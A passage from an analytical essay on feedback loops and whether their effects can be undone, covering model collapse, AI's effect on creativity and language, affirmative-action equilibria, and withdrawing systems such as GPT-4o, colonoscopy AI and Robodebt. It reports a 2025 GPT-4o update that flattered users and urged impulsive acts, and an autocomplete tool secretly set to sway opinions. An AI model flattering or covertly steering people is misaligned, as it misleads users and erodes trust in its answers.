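Keeping the old data thus limits the damage without undoing it. Gerstgrasser and colleagues repeated the experiment with 200,000 photographs of faces. The quality of the generated faces still fell when they kept the old data, but much more slowly than when they replaced it. The faces continued to vary in major features such as gender, but minor details such as glasses and accessories disappeared.

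*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) calls collapse inevitable when models train only on generated data. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) argues that keeping even 1 per cent real data fundamentally changes the outcome. However, *Context Collapse* describes a proof that as little as 0.1 per cent synthetic data can stop models from improving further.

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because researchers have not agreed on what collapse means (*A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse*, 2025). In their mathematical analysis, Gerstgrasser and colleagues use the word for errors that grow without limit. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) uses it for a model whose error is much larger than it would have been after training on the same amount of natural data. A model can avoid the first kind of collapse and still undergo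 the second. The second definition is more useful for judging reversibility because it compares the model with one that had no feedback loop.

Developers deliberately use generated text to improve their models, and they can check it first, for example by keeping only the computer programs that pass a test. The check adds information that the earlier model's output did not contain. Developers don't get this benefit from text they collect from the web without checking.

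### Why clean text is hard to recover

A developer who wants to train a new model without the influence of earlier ones will find it hard to remove the pages they generated, because much generated text on the web is unlabelled and hard to tell apart from human writing. *SynthSentry* (2026) proposes a way to detect contaminated training data, and notes that the earlier experiments on collapse offered no procedure for deciding whether an unlabelled corpus is affected.

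An imperfect detector leaves many generated pages in a training corpus. Suppose 300,000 of a million web pages are generated, and a detector catches 90 per cent of them but wrongly flags 5 per cent of the human pages. Filtering leaves 665,000 human pages and 30,000 generated ones, so 4.3 per cent of the corpus is still generated. It also removes 35,000 human pages, probably including many by people whose style resembles a chatbot's. A stricter detector would remove more generated pages, but also more human ones. Labelling a page when a model writes it takes almost no effort, whereas finding it years later among billions of others is laborious and unreliable. In that sense the contamination is irreversible in practice, even though each page is easy to delete once found.

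The developer could instead go back to text from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. If someone kept a copy, that text can restore rare words and facts that later corpora have lost. But it doesn't cover later events, and any newer text the developer adds to fill that gap may include generated pages. It also can't supply what people would have written after 2022 if chatbots had not existed.

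Mixing the output of several companies' models offers only partial protection. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) reports that variety among models helps, but existing models may be too similar for mixing them to make much difference. The Decoder describes a study in which different companies' models converged on the same concepts in open-ended tasks, sometimes with identical phrasing. *We're Different, We're the Same* (2025) found that models' answers to creative prompts resembled one another much more than people's answers did, even after accounting for similarity between models from the same family.

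### Ideas after ChatGPT is taken away

In *When ChatGPT is gone*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tested what remains when people lose access to a chatbot. Sixty-one university students completed two creative tasks a day for a week. In one, they had three minutes to list unusual uses for an everyday object, and in the other they proposed new features for a product. Everyone worked without help on the first and last days. On the five days between, 31 used ChatGPT and 30 worked alone. Thirty days after the experiment, both groups listed uses for a sponge without help.

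ChatGPT greatly improved the students' results while they had it. On day 6, their lists of uses scored 39.8 for novelty, compared with 14.8 in the control group. On day 7, without ChatGPT, they scored 17.6 and the control group scored 13.0, a difference that was no longer statistically significant (P = 0.053). Liu and colleagues also used software to score how similar in meaning each group's answers were to one another, with higher scores for more similar answers.

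| Day | ChatGPT group | Control group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (before ChatGPT) | 0.35 | 0.36 | −0.01 |
| 6 (last day with ChatGPT) | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.15 |
| 7 (first day without it) | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.03 |
| 30 (follow-up) | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.06 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that creativity returns to its old level but similarity persists. Yet four-fifths of the gap in similarity disappeared the day after the students lost ChatGPT. The remaining gap was larger on day 30 than on day 7, which is odd if the students were slowly recovering. The object used in each day's task may explain the increase, since the control group's similarity ranged from 0.30 to 0.48 depending on the task.

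The study reports a P value of 0.001 or less for the difference on day 30, but this may overstate the certainty. Thirty-one people form 465 pairs, and one student with unusual ideas affects 30 of them, so the pairs are not independent observations. Some students may also have kept using ChatGPT in the weeks before the follow-up. The paper's text reports no difference in novelty between the groups on day 30, but one of its tables shows significantly higher novelty among the former ChatGPT users (P = 0.038). *Does AI Undermine Human Creativity?*, by birolbaskan, recounts that the study later spread online with a claim of permanent harm, which one follow-up after 30 days can't support.

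*Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* (Kumar, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) reports larger experiments with a much shorter delay. In one, 460 people listed uses for three objects. Some saw ideas from a language model, some saw its general strategies for coming up with ideas, and a control group had no help. After playing a computer game for a minute, everyone listed uses for a new object unaided. People who had seen ideas did not differ detectably from the control group. Those who had seen strategies produced ideas that were less original than the control group's and remained more alike.

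This suggests that a way of thinking carries over more easily than a particular idea. Someone can apply a strategy to any object, but a clever use for a tyre is little help in finding uses for a bottle. However, the experiment took only about 12 minutes, so it isn't evidence for or against the result at 30 days.

The effect on diversity also depends on how people use the model. In *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025), people's ideas became more diverse after they worked with an assistant that asked them questions. In *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026), people and AI agents produced stories in six stages, from planning to final revision. Stories written entirely by AI were less diverse than those written entirely by people. When a person wrote only the plan, the stories became more diverse and stayed so through all the later AI stages. The AI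 agents tended to keep and elaborate what was already in a story, whereas people more often cut or transformed it. Early contributions therefore tend to last when AI handles the later stages, whether they are a model's clichés or a person's original ideas.

### Changes in how people write and speak

Outside the laboratory, published text has changed since chatbots became common. Lee (2026), in *AI로 쓴 글은 왜 다 비슷할까*, describes a study by Juzek of news articles in 34 languages. The 20 words that AI models favour most became more frequent in 26 of the languages, and the average increase was 15.1 per cent. 刘 (2026), in *AI与人*, a Chinese news report, describes an analysis of more than 400,000 scientific articles, which found that articles became more alike in content and style after ChatGPT's release. Word counts alone can miss this kind of convergence. *LLM-Era College Admissions Essays Exhibit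 Paradoxical Semantic Trends*, a study of 372,793 essays, proposes that AI can make vocabulary more varied while the ideas become more alike.

None of this shows that people themselves have changed. If a journalist pastes in a chatbot's paragraph, words typical of AI become more common in the news even though the journalist's own vocabulary is the same, and new articles would no longer be affected once the journalist stopped. Light editing by AI can also have a large effect. Nature Asia reports that variation in writing complexity fell by 21 to 50 per cent when researchers had three language models rewrite human texts.

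Speech is better evidence than writing that people themselves have changed, since they seldom read a chatbot's sentences aloud in conversation. Qiu and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Yakura and colleagues that found evidence that language models influence how people speak. But because chatbots are still widely used, this finding doesn't show that the change would last if people stopped using them.

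An experiment described by 刘 comes closer to testing that. Researchers secretly instructed an autocomplete tool to favour either a positive or a negative view of social media. Its suggestions affected what people wrote and still influenced their opinions in surveys weeks later. The experiment does not show how much longer the effect lasts.

New habits could also spread to people who don't use language models. Zhivar Sourati, who studies the models' effects on writing, told USC Dornsife that non-users may still feel pressure to write and think like users. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2026) develop this worry more broadly in an opinion article, *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought*. If people copied one another, a style could persist after the model that started it was gone. However, many people now avoid words that sound as if AI wrote them, according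 to 刘, which works against this spread.

Companies regularly replace one chatbot version with another, which lets researchers study lasting effects on language without having to remove chatbots from a country. If an old version overused a word that its successors use normally, researchers could track that word in recorded speech after the change. A decline over months would indicate that the effect lingered but was temporary. If the word stayed common, it would have become part of the language, and later models would learn it from people who had never used the old version.

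## Can a temporary correction move an entrenched system for good?

Hysteresis can preserve a repair as well as damage. In the invented recommender with two resting states, the favoured kind of video holds 98 per cent of exposure when the penalty k is 0.5, and only a penalty above 0.633 dislodges it. The operator can return k to 0.5 once the share has fallen below the dividing line at one half. At k = 0.7, the share falls to 59 per cent after four periods and 30 per cent after five. If the operator lowers k after four periods, the share climbs back to 98 per cent. If the operator lowers it after five, the share keeps falling to 2 per cent and stays there. A penalty of 0.9 needs only two periods, while a penalty of 0.6 never works, however long it lasts.

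A loop with one resting state, such as the viewing-time example, returns to that state when the correction ends, so an operator who wants a different result has to keep intervening. Economists have studied the same problem in hiring, asking whether a quota or preference for a disadvantaged group must be permanent.

### How equal groups settle at different levels

*Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?* (Coate and Loury, 1993) describes employers who choose workers for a better job knowing only each worker's group and the result of an imperfect test of skill. Workers decide beforehand whether learning the skill is worthwhile. If employers believe that few members of a group are skilled, they demand a higher score from that group. This can make learning less worthwhile, so fewer members learn, and the belief turns out to be correct.

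A worker who faces the passing score s learns the skill if the cost is no more than

ω × [F_u(s) − F_q(s)],

where ω is the value of the better job, and F_u(s) and F_q(s) are the chances that an unskilled and a skilled worker score below s. The bracket is therefore the amount by which skill raises the chance of promotion. A belief is self-confirming if it leads employers to set a standard at which exactly the expected share of workers learn.

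In an example based on one of Coate and Loury's, the test result can be pass, fail or unclear. Skilled workers get an unclear result 30 per cent of the time and otherwise pass, while unskilled workers get one 20 per cent of the time and otherwise fail. The better job is worth 0.7 to a worker, and workers' costs of learning the skill are spread evenly between 0 and 1. An employer gains 2 by promoting a skilled worker and loses 3 by promoting an unskilled one, so promoting someone with an unclear result is worthwhile only if at least half of their group is skilled.

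If employers promote workers with unclear results, skill raises the chance of promotion from 20 to 100 per cent. Promotion is worth 0.7 to a worker, so the increase is worth 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, and 56 per cent of workers learn. If employers reject unclear results, skill raises the chance from 0 to 70 per cent, which is worth 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, and 49 per cent learn. Promoting workers with unclear results is the right choice only if more than half of workers are skilled, so each policy is right for the workforce it produces. Two groups with the same abilities and learning costs can therefore stay at different skill levels indefinitely. A single employer can't change this by lowering its standard, because workers decide whether to learn before they know which employer they will meet.

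### Why a quota can end the gap or sustain it

Suppose a law requires employers who promote 65 per cent of the favoured group and 34 per cent of the other to promote both at the same rate. If the other group is small, say 3 per cent of workers, the cheapest way to comply is to promote all its members with unclear results and some who failed. Coate and Loury call this patronising. It weakens members' incentive to become skilled, because they now have a better chance of promotion without skills. The skilled share of the group falls from 49 per cent to 48.3 per cent in the first round and eventually to 44 per cent. Promotion rates are equal, but employers now correctly believe that fewer of the group's members are skilled than before. When the quota ends, employers go back to rejecting members with unclear results, and the skilled share returns to 49 per cent.

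Small changes to the numbers reverse the result. In the second column below, a job is worth 0.6 to workers, and the employer gains 4 from hiring a skilled worker and loses 5 from hiring an unskilled one.

| | Job worth 0.7 | Job worth 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled share at which employers accept unclear results | 50% | 45.5% |
| Skilled share of the favoured group | 56% | 48% |
| Skilled share of the other group before the quota | 49% | 42% |
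| The same group under a lasting quota | 44% | 48% |
| The same group after the quota ends | 49% | 48% |

The length of the quota matters in the second case. The skilled share is 45.3 per cent after five rounds and 45.6 per cent after six. If the government drops the quota after five rounds, the share falls back to 42 per cent, but if it drops the quota after six, the share rises to 48 per cent.

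The two cases differ in whether a small gap between the groups grows or shrinks. Suppose the favoured group's skilled share is π and the other group's is slightly lower. Each percentage point of shortfall then leads employers to promote enough failing workers to cause a shortfall of π/(1 − π) points in the next round. That is 1.27 points when π is 56 per cent, so the gap widens, and 0.92 points when π is 48 per cent, so it closes.

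Coate and Loury prove more generally that a quota leaves employers with the same belief about both groups if a higher standard always reduces the share of workers promoted, even after workers adjust their learning. As a rough guide, this condition holds when the test reveals little, or when the average worker would find the skill a poor investment even with the strongest incentives. However, employers may end up thinking less of the favoured group than they did before.

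Paying workers can succeed where the quota fails. In the first case, if the government adds a bonus of 0.01 to the value of the better job for members of the disadvantaged group, the skilled share rises to 49.7 per cent and drops back when the bonus ends. A bonus of 0.02 raises it to 50.4 per cent, which is enough for employers to start accepting unclear results. The share then climbs to 57.6 per cent and falls only to 56 per cent when the bonus ends. A large payment to employers for promoting the group can backfire, since they may lower their standards so far that workers no longer gain from learning. But if employers promote nobody from a group, no bonus for workers can help, because they have no chance of earning it. Coate and Loury think only a quota could make progress in that case.

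### When a learned model makes the decisions

Liu, Wilson and colleagues (2019), in *The Disparate Equilibria of Algorithmic Decision Making when Individuals Invest Rationally*, replace the single test score with a classifier that can use many facts about each applicant. People still invest in becoming qualified when the reward, multiplied by the gain in their chance of acceptance, exceeds the cost. If some classifier can identify qualified people in every group perfectly, the loop has only one resting state in which anybody invests. If no classifier can, using a separate rule for each group may create several, and a group that starts with few qualified members can get stuck at a low level that it might have escaped under a shared rule. In either case, subsidising the cost of becoming qualified raises the disadvantaged group's resting level while the subsidy is in force. The gain lasts after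 the subsidy ends only if the group has reached the range from which it would move to a better resting state unaided.

Whether such a range exists depends partly on how acceptance affects people's later qualifications. In *How Do Fair Decisions Fare in Long-term Qualification?*, Zhang, Tu and colleagues (2020) consider two possibilities. Acceptance may help people become or remain qualified, which they call the "leg-up" effect, or it may make them less likely to do so, which they call the "lack of motivation" effect. They prove that the system has at least one resting state if the decision threshold responds smoothly to qualification rates, and they give conditions under which there is only one.

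With lack of motivation, a more qualified group gets accepted more often, which lowers its future qualification rate, so the feedback loop pushes the rate towards a single level. With a leg-up, acceptance raises the future rate, so there can be two stable levels. Suppose that after acceptance, unqualified people have a 30 per cent chance of becoming qualified by the next year and qualified people have a 90 per cent chance of staying so. After rejection, the chances are 10 and 70 per cent. A group that is always accepted settles at 75 per cent qualified, and one that is always rejected settles at 25 per cent. If a college accepts everyone from groups that are at least half qualified and nobody from the rest, both levels sustain themselves. But if the college had to accept everyone from the lower group for two years, the group's rate would rise from 25 to 45 and then 57 per cent, and the college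 would keep accepting the group under its own rule.

Hu and Chen (2017), in *A Short-term Intervention for Long-term Fairness in the Labor Market*, propose a temporary hiring rule. Workers in their model start in an entry-level job and later compete for permanent ones. The rule requires firms to hire from each group in proportion to its population, but only at entry level. As more members of a group do good work, the group's reputation improves, which makes it easier for its next generation to acquire skills. Hu and Chen prove that under this rule the groups' reputations converge to the same level. The rule constrains firms less and less, until they would hire in the same proportions without it. If demand for skilled workers is high enough to keep wages at their maximum, the disadvantaged group ends up better off than under group-blind hiring, and the other group is no worse off.

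This result differs from Coate and Loury's because Hu and Chen assume that firms can see exactly how much each worker has invested. Workers below their group's threshold never get skilled jobs, so firms can't meet the quota by hiring people who have learned nothing. The proof also applies only while the rule is in force. Unequal resting states are still possible once it ends, so a large enough shock could then reopen the gap.

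### A temporary dose of randomness

Changing how players learn can also move them between resting states. Yang, Piliouras and Basanta (2018) study two players in *Bifurcation Mechanism Design* who repeatedly choose between two options using a form of Q-learning, the trial-and-error method used in the pricing simulations. If both choose the first option, they earn 10 and 2. If both choose the second, they earn 5 and 4. If they choose different options, they earn nothing. Each player has a "temperature", and a higher temperature makes that player's choices more random.

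At first the players' temperatures are 1 and 2, and they choose the first option 5 and 14 per cent of the time, respectively. Yang and colleagues raise the first player's temperature to 5, which leaves only one resting state, in which that player chooses the first option about 57 per cent of the time. When they lower the temperature back to 1, the first player chooses the first option 99.7 per cent of the time. Every setting is the same as at the start, but the players have moved to the other resting state. In one application, the temporary change is a flat tax that takes 80 per cent of the first player's earnings.

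Yang and colleagues judge the outcome by the players' combined earnings, which rise from about 7.5 to 8.7 a round. The first player gains 3.1, but the second loses 1.8. The result also depends on the second player's temperature. If it were below about 1.44, raising the first player's temperature far enough and then lowering it would return the system to its original state. And if both players' incentives favour the first option at least as strongly as the second, no temporary rise in temperature can move them from the first to the second. Someone planning such a correction therefore needs to know where the system will settle afterwards.

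### What happened when real preferences ended

The best evidence on temporary preferences comes from Executive Order 11246, a US rule that required larger firms with federal contracts to make a good-faith effort to employ minorities in proportion to their share of the qualified local workforce. Firms win and lose contracts, so the rule was temporary for many of them. Using records from 1978 to 2004, Miller compared 36,030 workplaces that became contractors and later stopped with workplaces that never held a contract (*The Persistent Effect of Temporary Affirmative Action*, 2017).

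Before the first contract, the Black share of employees was on the same trend in both groups. Five years after it, the share had risen by about 0.8 percentage points, from an average of 13.5 per cent. In the five years after the last contract, it rose by another 0.8 points. The workplaces also grew while they had contracts and shrank when the contracts ended, so losing a contract did have some effect. The gains lasted just as well at firms that didn't win another contract, which makes it less likely that firms kept up their efforts in the hope of winning one.

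Coate and Loury's mechanism probably can't explain this, because a rule that applies to scattered employers hardly changes a worker's reasons to learn a skill. Miller suggests that firms invested in better ways to assess applicants, such as job tests and links with schools, and kept using them because they had already paid most of the cost. The records can't rule out other explanations, including a change in employers' beliefs. Miller concludes that a workplace can have more than one stable racial mix.

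The lasting effect also makes the policy easy to underestimate. Earlier research mostly found little or no effect after the early 1980s, when the government cut funding for enforcement. Miller points out that those studies compared contractors with all non-contractors, including former contractors whose workforces the rule had already changed.

Police departments provide a second test. *Does Temporary Affirmative Action Produce Persistent Effects?* (Miller and Segal, 2012) found that affirmative action plans externally imposed after discrimination lawsuits raised Black employment by 4.5 to 6.2 percentage points relative to national trends. The gains did not erode in the fifteen years after the plans ended, although further growth slowed significantly. A 2008 draft by Miller and Segal describes data on 140 lawsuits and 479 large agencies over 33 years.

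Long careers could produce the same pattern without any lasting change in hiring. McCrary, in *The Effect of Court-Ordered Hiring Quotas*, estimates that quotas raised the Black share of newly hired officers by 14 percentage points. Suppose a department has such a quota for ten years, replaces 4 per cent of its officers each year, and keeps every officer for exactly 25 years. The quota raises the Black share of the whole force by 5.6 points. If hiring then returns to its old pattern, the share doesn't fall for fifteen years, because no officer hired under the quota retires before then. Some officers leave early, so this can't fully explain the result, but fifteen years of stable totals is weaker evidence of hysteresis than it looks. Miller's result is harder to explain this way because the Black share kept rising after the rule ended.

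More recent evidence is less encouraging. *Is Affirmative Action in Employment Still Effective in the 21st Century?* (2022) applies a design based on Miller's to firms that came under the same order between 2001 and 2014. It finds no increase in their share of Black workers, and therefore no gain that could persist after the order stopped applying to them. Its analysis of audited workplaces suggests that firms could comply with the law as written without changing the makeup of their workforce.

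University admissions provide evidence that, even after years of racial preferences, Hispanic women's gains depended on the policy continuing. *The Long-Run Impacts of Banning Affirmative Action in US Higher Education* (Antman, Duncan and Lovenheim, 2024) compared people from under-represented groups with others before and after states banned racial preferences in admissions. In the first four states with bans, Hispanic women's earnings fell by 8.1 per cent and their employment rate by 3.6 percentage points, Higher Ed Dive reports.

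### Telling which kind of system it is

A small trial can be misleading about whether a temporary correction would have lasting effects. The penalty of 0.6 and the bonus of 0.01 both wore off completely, but slightly stronger versions would have had permanent effects. Many people's credit scores also lost the gains they made after a bankruptcy record was deleted, but that doesn't show what a larger change would have done.

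Measuring the feedback near the current resting state has the same weakness. When the favoured videos have 98 per cent of exposure, one extra percentage point adds only about 0.17 points in the next period, so the loop looks strongly self-correcting, as any stable system does near its resting point. The sign of a second stable state is a range further away where one extra point adds more than one point in the next period.

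A more informative test is to run corrections of several strengths and lengths in randomly chosen places, end them all, and keep measuring. If the loop has one resting state and responds linearly, the effects all fade at the same proportional rate, so a correction that moves the system twice as far still has twice the effect at any later date. If there are two resting states, the effects of weak corrections fade, while those of corrections beyond some threshold last or even grow, as with four and five periods of the higher penalty. The measurements should cover new decisions, such as who gets hired this year, because slow turnover alone can keep totals high.

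Each trial also has to include the whole loop. An experiment at one firm can show whether that firm keeps using a better job test, but it can't test Coate and Loury's mechanism, because workers decide whether to train based on what they expect from employers in general. Testing that mechanism would take a trial across entire local labour markets, long enough for a new group of workers to make that decision.

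Where a trial is impossible, an observer can compare groups or places that face the same rules but have settled at different levels. The different levels point to two resting states only if the groups or places are alike in everything the loop can't change. Coate and Loury show that a group with worse schools, which make it harder to gain skills, can settle at a lower level even when employers hold no false or self-fulfilling belief about it. A temporary quota would not remove the difference in schools, and a modest one could widen the gap in skills while it lasted.

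## What does it cost to withdraw a system that people depend on?

Withdrawing a model can be difficult and expensive, even if its feedback loop would undo itself once the model was gone, because people arrange their work and lives around the model while it runs. The operator has to restore the earlier software, users have to manage without the system again, and someone has to repair any harm it did. The time and money required vary enormously. In 2025 OpenAI restored an earlier version of a model in about a day. By the end of that year the Dutch government had spent €6.9 billion on correcting its wrongful demands for the repayment of childcare benefits, and it expected the work to take another two years.

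### A rollback that took a day

GPT-4o had been available in ChatGPT for almost a year when OpenAI began releasing an update to it on 24 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, 27 April, OpenAI's staff had concluded that something was wrong. That night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version. They did this over about 24 hours to keep the service stable.

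The fault came partly from a feedback loop. OpenAI trains its chatbots by rewarding answers that score well on several measures, and the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. In a small trial before the launch, users also seemed to like the new version. OpenAI gave this more weight than the views of some expert testers, who thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The trial was poorly suited to catching the error because it relied on users' approval, as the training partly had.

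OpenAI could easily roll back the GPT‑4o update because it still had the old version and nobody had used the new one for more than about five days, which left little time to come to rely on it. Most of the pressure from users also favoured the rollback. But restoring the old version did nothing for people who had already acted on the new one's advice. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If the update led one in 100,000 of them to make a bad decision, that would be 5,000 people, and OpenAI would have had no simple way to find them.

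### A retirement that took six months

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT, according to company release notes reported in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (Willison, 2025). OpenAI had promoted GPT-5 as better at programming and less prone to making things up, but many users cared more that it behaved differently. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) records complaints that GPT-5 had forgotten its rapport with users and could not follow the private language they had developed with GPT-4o. It also notes that some users spoke of the first "killing" of an AI model.

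OpenAI gave way within a day. On 8 August its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that Plus subscribers could keep using GPT-4o, in a statement that Willison also quoted. After GPT-5's turbulent first week, the company made GPT-4o available again to all paying users, and Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users*.

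People had had fifteen months to build habits around GPT-4o, which made withdrawing it much harder, even though restoring the software was as easy in August as it had been in April. OpenAI (2026) says it brought the model back because some subscribers needed more time to move important uses, such as coming up with creative ideas, to another model, and some preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style. More notice would have helped the subscribers who needed time to switch. It would have done less for people who were attached to GPT-4o itself, because even a replacement that was better at every task might lack the qualities they missed.

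The protest became known as Keep4o. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted about 57,400 of its social media posts by theme. Posts about OpenAI's response and whether users could trust the company (15.3 per cent) were about as common as posts about people's experiences with GPT-4o (14.9 per cent). A further 10.9 per cent concerned the campaign itself. The posts came only from people who cared enough to write them, so they can't show how common these views were among all ChatGPT users.

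OpenAI then tried to give the newer models what people had liked about the old one. It added a "Friendly" style and controls for warmth and enthusiasm, and says that feedback from GPT-4o's users directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. On 29 January 2026 it announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, giving users 15 days' notice. By then only 0.1 per cent of users chose GPT-4o on a given day, though out of 500 million users that would be half a million people. If the percentage is a share of all ChatGPT users, it also understates demand, because OpenAI had restored the model only for paying users.

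*Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that some of those who remained tried to build their own versions. GPT-4o stayed available through the API, which lets other companies' programs send requests to a model, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. People who had moved to GPT-5.1 had to move again when OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT on 11 March, less than a month after GPT-4o.

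Users' protests show how hard it will be to withdraw a model, but they are weak evidence that the model should stay. A company that measures only what users like can't distinguish a model that helps them from one they have merely become attached to. Users' approval had helped produce a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI considered unsafe enough to remove in April, and OpenAI brought GPT-4o back in August because users liked it.

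### Can doctors still manage without AI?

Researchers can measure dependence more clearly in medicine, because they can count what doctors find when the AI is off. In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that installed such software in late 2021 for a trial in which the date determined whether it was on or off. They compared examinations from the three months before the software arrived with those from AI-free days in the three months after, leaving out each centre's first 100 procedures to allow for doctors getting used to the tool. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

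Before the software was introduced, these doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4 per cent). Afterwards, when working without it, they found one in 145 of 648 (22.4 per cent). The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. When they used the AI, they found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of examinations, which was no better than their rate before the software was introduced. If the fall is real, someone who compared only the later examinations, with and without AI, would credit the software with a benefit that came from doctors getting worse without it. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that this has exaggerated the benefit of AI in some randomised trials.

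But other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 before the software to 1,382 after it. Venet Osmani, quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, suggested that a heavier workload could have left doctors with less time or made them more tired. The patients differed too. The result held when Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, but Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks other differences probably remained. Zhou also points out that the study lacked data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which can strongly affect how much they find.

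The harm to patients may also have been smaller than the headline suggests, because the average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, was almost the same before and after (0.062 and 0.063 per examination). Budzyń and colleagues said in a published reply to correspondents that they had meant to generate hypotheses, not to settle the question. The correspondents included van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), whose letter, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, has the same title as the study.

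Osmani doubted that doctors averaging almost 28 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might have changed their habits instead. In an experiment that Budzyń and colleagues cite, doctors moved their eyes less when AI was marking polyps for them. Withdrawing the software would be easier if only habits had changed, since a doctor may drop a habit within weeks, while a lost skill could require retraining.

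The Polish study can't separate the two, because the doctors kept using AI on other days. A later Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they had it and after it was taken away. The trial counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, so its rates are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

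| | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, on other days in the same period | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced doctors | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% | not measured |
| Norway, experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | not measured | 27.2% |
| Norway, inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | not measured | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group did significantly worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may disappear once doctors stop using the software, which would make it persistence rather than hysteresis.

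This is reassuring but not conclusive. The experienced Norwegian doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it and had nothing to lose. A moderate loss is also possible, since the 95 per cent range for these doctors includes a fall in their detection rate from 28.3 to about 23 per cent. The inexperienced doctors did benefit from the software, but the practice they gained in the roughly 17 months between the first and last phases of their trial could have hidden a loss. Pedersen and colleagues raise the same problem with a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which detection without AI held steady. An editorial on that study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls it a reassuring signal.

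The review *Augmentation or erosion* found direct evidence that clinicians lose skills through AI in only one study, the Polish one. The difficulty of restoring doctors' unaided skills therefore looks small or short-lived so far. But all the doctors in both trials had learned to examine a bowel before they had AI. Someone who trains with the software from the start has no earlier unaided skill to return to, so withdrawing the AI would mean teaching that person to work without it for the first time.

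Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals measure performance with and without AI separately and schedule regular practice with it switched off. But if the Polish figures are right, in about three of every hundred examinations on AI-free days, doctors miss an adenoma that AI would have helped them find. Van de Sande and colleagues also suggest simulations, which avoid that risk but can't show how closely a doctor looks at a real patient at the end of a long day.

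### Paying for the harm

Some systems harm people so badly that much work remains after they are stopped. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from July 2015 to November 2019, was used to find people who had been overpaid social security benefits. It took a person's yearly income from tax records and spread it evenly over the year's 26 fortnights. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost their job and claimed benefits, would appear to have hidden A$1,000 a fortnight while on benefits, even though they had correctly reported earning nothing. Anyone who could not explain the difference got a bill.

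A wrongful debt costs as much to repair whether a formula or a learned model produced it, so Australia's Robodebt scheme is relevant here, although it used a fixed formula that did not learn from its results and was therefore not a deployment feedback loop. Few learned models have led to repairs on this scale. The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, according to the judge who approved the latest settlement (Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*). Tribunals had repeatedly rejected income averaging as a basis for such debts. Beach found that by 2017 the debts clearly had no proper legal basis, but the government continued for another two and a half years. If it raised debts at a steady rate, stopping two and a half years earlier would have prevented more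 than half of them.

Victims first reached a settlement in 2020, and a court approved it in June 2021. Beach puts the settlement at about A$112 million, but iTnews' *Gov offers another $475m compensation for Robodebt victims* puts it at A$1.8 billion. The larger figure is close to the sum of the A$112 million and all the wrongful debts, so it probably includes money the government refunded or stopped demanding.

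The victims' lawyers appealed that settlement in September 2024, after a public inquiry uncovered new evidence about what ministers and officials had known, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. On 23 June 2026 the court approved another A$475 million in compensation, plus A$13.5 million for legal costs and up to A$60 million for working out who should get what. Garbutt-Young's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* reports that about 125,000 people have registered for a share. A company that funded the lawsuit gets A$35 million of the compensation, so if all of those people qualify, they will receive an average of about A$3,500 each. The first payments are expected by the end of 2026, seven years after the scheme ended, according to the Department of Social Services' *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax*.

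From roughly 2005 to 2019, the Dutch tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanded that they repay childcare benefits, often in full because of a minor mistake. Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), which contains the government's answers to members of parliament, lists the costs since then.

| | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits |
|---|---|---|
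| Period of wrongful demands | 4 years and 4 months | about 15 years |
| People affected | about 433,000 people billed | 43,753 recognised victims by the end of 2025 |
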